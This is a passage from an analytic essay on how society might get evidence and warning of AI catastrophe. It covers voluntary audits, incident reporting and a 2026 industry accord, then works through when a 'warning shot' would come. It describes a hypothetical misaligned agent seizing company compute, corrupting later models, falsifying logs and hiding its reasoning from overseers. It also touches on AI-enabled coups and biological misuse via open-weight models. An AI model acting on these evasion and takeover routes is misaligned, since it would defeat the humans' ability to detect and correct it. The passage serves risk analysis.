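A good report from a voluntary inspection is also weaker evidence if the company can suppress bad ones, because readers will then see mostly good reports whatever the truth is. The company could fix this by promising before the inspection starts to publish the report, since a missing report would then be a bad sign.

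Incident reports provide more data than catastrophes do, because near misses are far more common. But a count of incidents is hard to interpret without the number of hours that agents worked, and it might rise only because companies have become more honest. Laws that require reporting would make companies less tempted to leave out embarrassing cases, but wouldn't reveal incidents that companies failed to notice. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

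Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The auditors could become a useful source of evidence if they can examine internal models and publish their findings. But the accord is voluntary, so for now their reports would have the same weakness as other voluntary inspections.

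Anthropic raised its published rating of misalignment risk in response to the incidents in hacking tests. Outsiders could check such changes more easily if companies stated in advance which findings would raise or lower their ratings.

### Whether to expect a warning

A warning shot is a serious but recoverable incident that shows people a catastrophe is possible. Whether one comes before a catastrophe depends on how often attempts fail visibly and how often they succeed. If each attempt has a 60% chance of failing visibly, a 30% chance of failing unnoticed and a 10% chance of success, the chance of a visible failure before the first success is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. If better concealment cuts visible failures to 10%, with success still at 10%, the chance falls to 50%. If a plotter waits until an attempt is 80% likely to succeed and 15% likely to fail visibly, the chance is only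 about 16%.

The Hugging Face attack was a warning about misalignment, and Cotra thinks it may be the clearest there will ever be. Later agents may understand much better that humans are watching. They could take over part of a company's computing power and corrupt its next models without attacking any outsider, so there might be no victim to raise the alarm and no investigation. If they also falsified the logs or stopped reasoning in readable English, anyone who did investigate might have to ask another AI system what had happened.

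I think capable agents that hide their misbehaviour would cause few visible incidents. But companies run enormous numbers of agents, and many will be clumsy, so more visible incidents are likely. These may be misleading if people fix the clumsy behaviour and then take the drop in incidents as a sign of safety.

Coups are less likely to give a useful warning. A failed attempt is usually public, but any one country sees few attempts, and a plotter who controls automated forces can wait until those forces are ready. The first warning may come from another country, which makes it easy for people at home to dismiss. It may also be a smaller step, such as a leader sending police robots against protesters after human officers have refused. A coup that relied on secret loyalties might give no warning unless auditors found one of the loyalties first.

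Biological misuse is probably the risk most likely to produce a warning, because so many attempts by novices would fail. Police might arrest someone with dangerous material, or a release might cause a small outbreak that health workers contain. But a release that makes nobody ill can go unnoticed, and even if an attempt is discovered, investigators may not learn that AI played a part. Developers can search their records for an attacker's conversations with a closed model. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer, the only record may be on that computer, which the police would have to find. A state programme or an experienced scientist could also succeed before any novice has failed.
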